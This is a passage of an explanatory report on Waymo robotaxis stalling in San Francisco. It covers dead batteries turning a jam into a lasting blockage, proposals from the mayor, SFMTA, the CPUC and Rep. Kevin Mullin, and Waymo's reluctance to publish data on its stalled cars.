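The dead batteries turned a temporary jam into a lasting one. A car waiting in traffic can leave when the road clears, but a car with an empty battery is an obstacle that no rule for giving way can move. The cars behind it keep draining their own batteries, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic. The original delay came from general congestion, with Waymos only part of the traffic, but the Waymos were all running on limited charge in the same jam, so they were all at risk of running out. An operator could reduce this risk by sending cars home while they still have enough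 charge for a long delay, or by keeping them away from the event.

Waymo has not published how many cars ran flat or how much charge they had when the jam began, so it is unclear whether the company sent cars out with too little reserve or whether the delay would have drained almost any of them.

### Official responses

San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis because that power belongs to the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. After the Fourth of July, Mayor Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle large crowds and unusual traffic before deploying them at major events. SFMTA had already asked for mandatory emergency plans, exercises to test them, and requirements that increase with fleet size, since a larger fleet can cause a larger failure. In September 2026, a CPUC commissioner issued a proposed decision in the commission's rulemaking on robotaxi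 services. It has no legal effect unless the commission approves it (CPUC, 2026).

U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin announced a bill in July 2026 that would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and a hotline staffed around the clock. It would also let officials mark off areas that driverless cars must avoid during an emergency. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* reports that Waymo supports standard rules for how companies work with emergency services. A quickly answered hotline would have helped in December, when the person on hold for 53 minutes could do nothing about the car in the road. However, these measures would mostly shorten blockages that have already formed.

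Engineers and regulators need to know how blockages start in order to prevent them, but companies have been reluctant to release that information. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It published the total three weeks later but not the place or length of each stop. SFMTA has asked the CPUC to reject such confidentiality claims. With the time and place of every stop, researchers could work out how many of the 1,593 cars were waiting for an answer and how many were waiting behind another Waymo.
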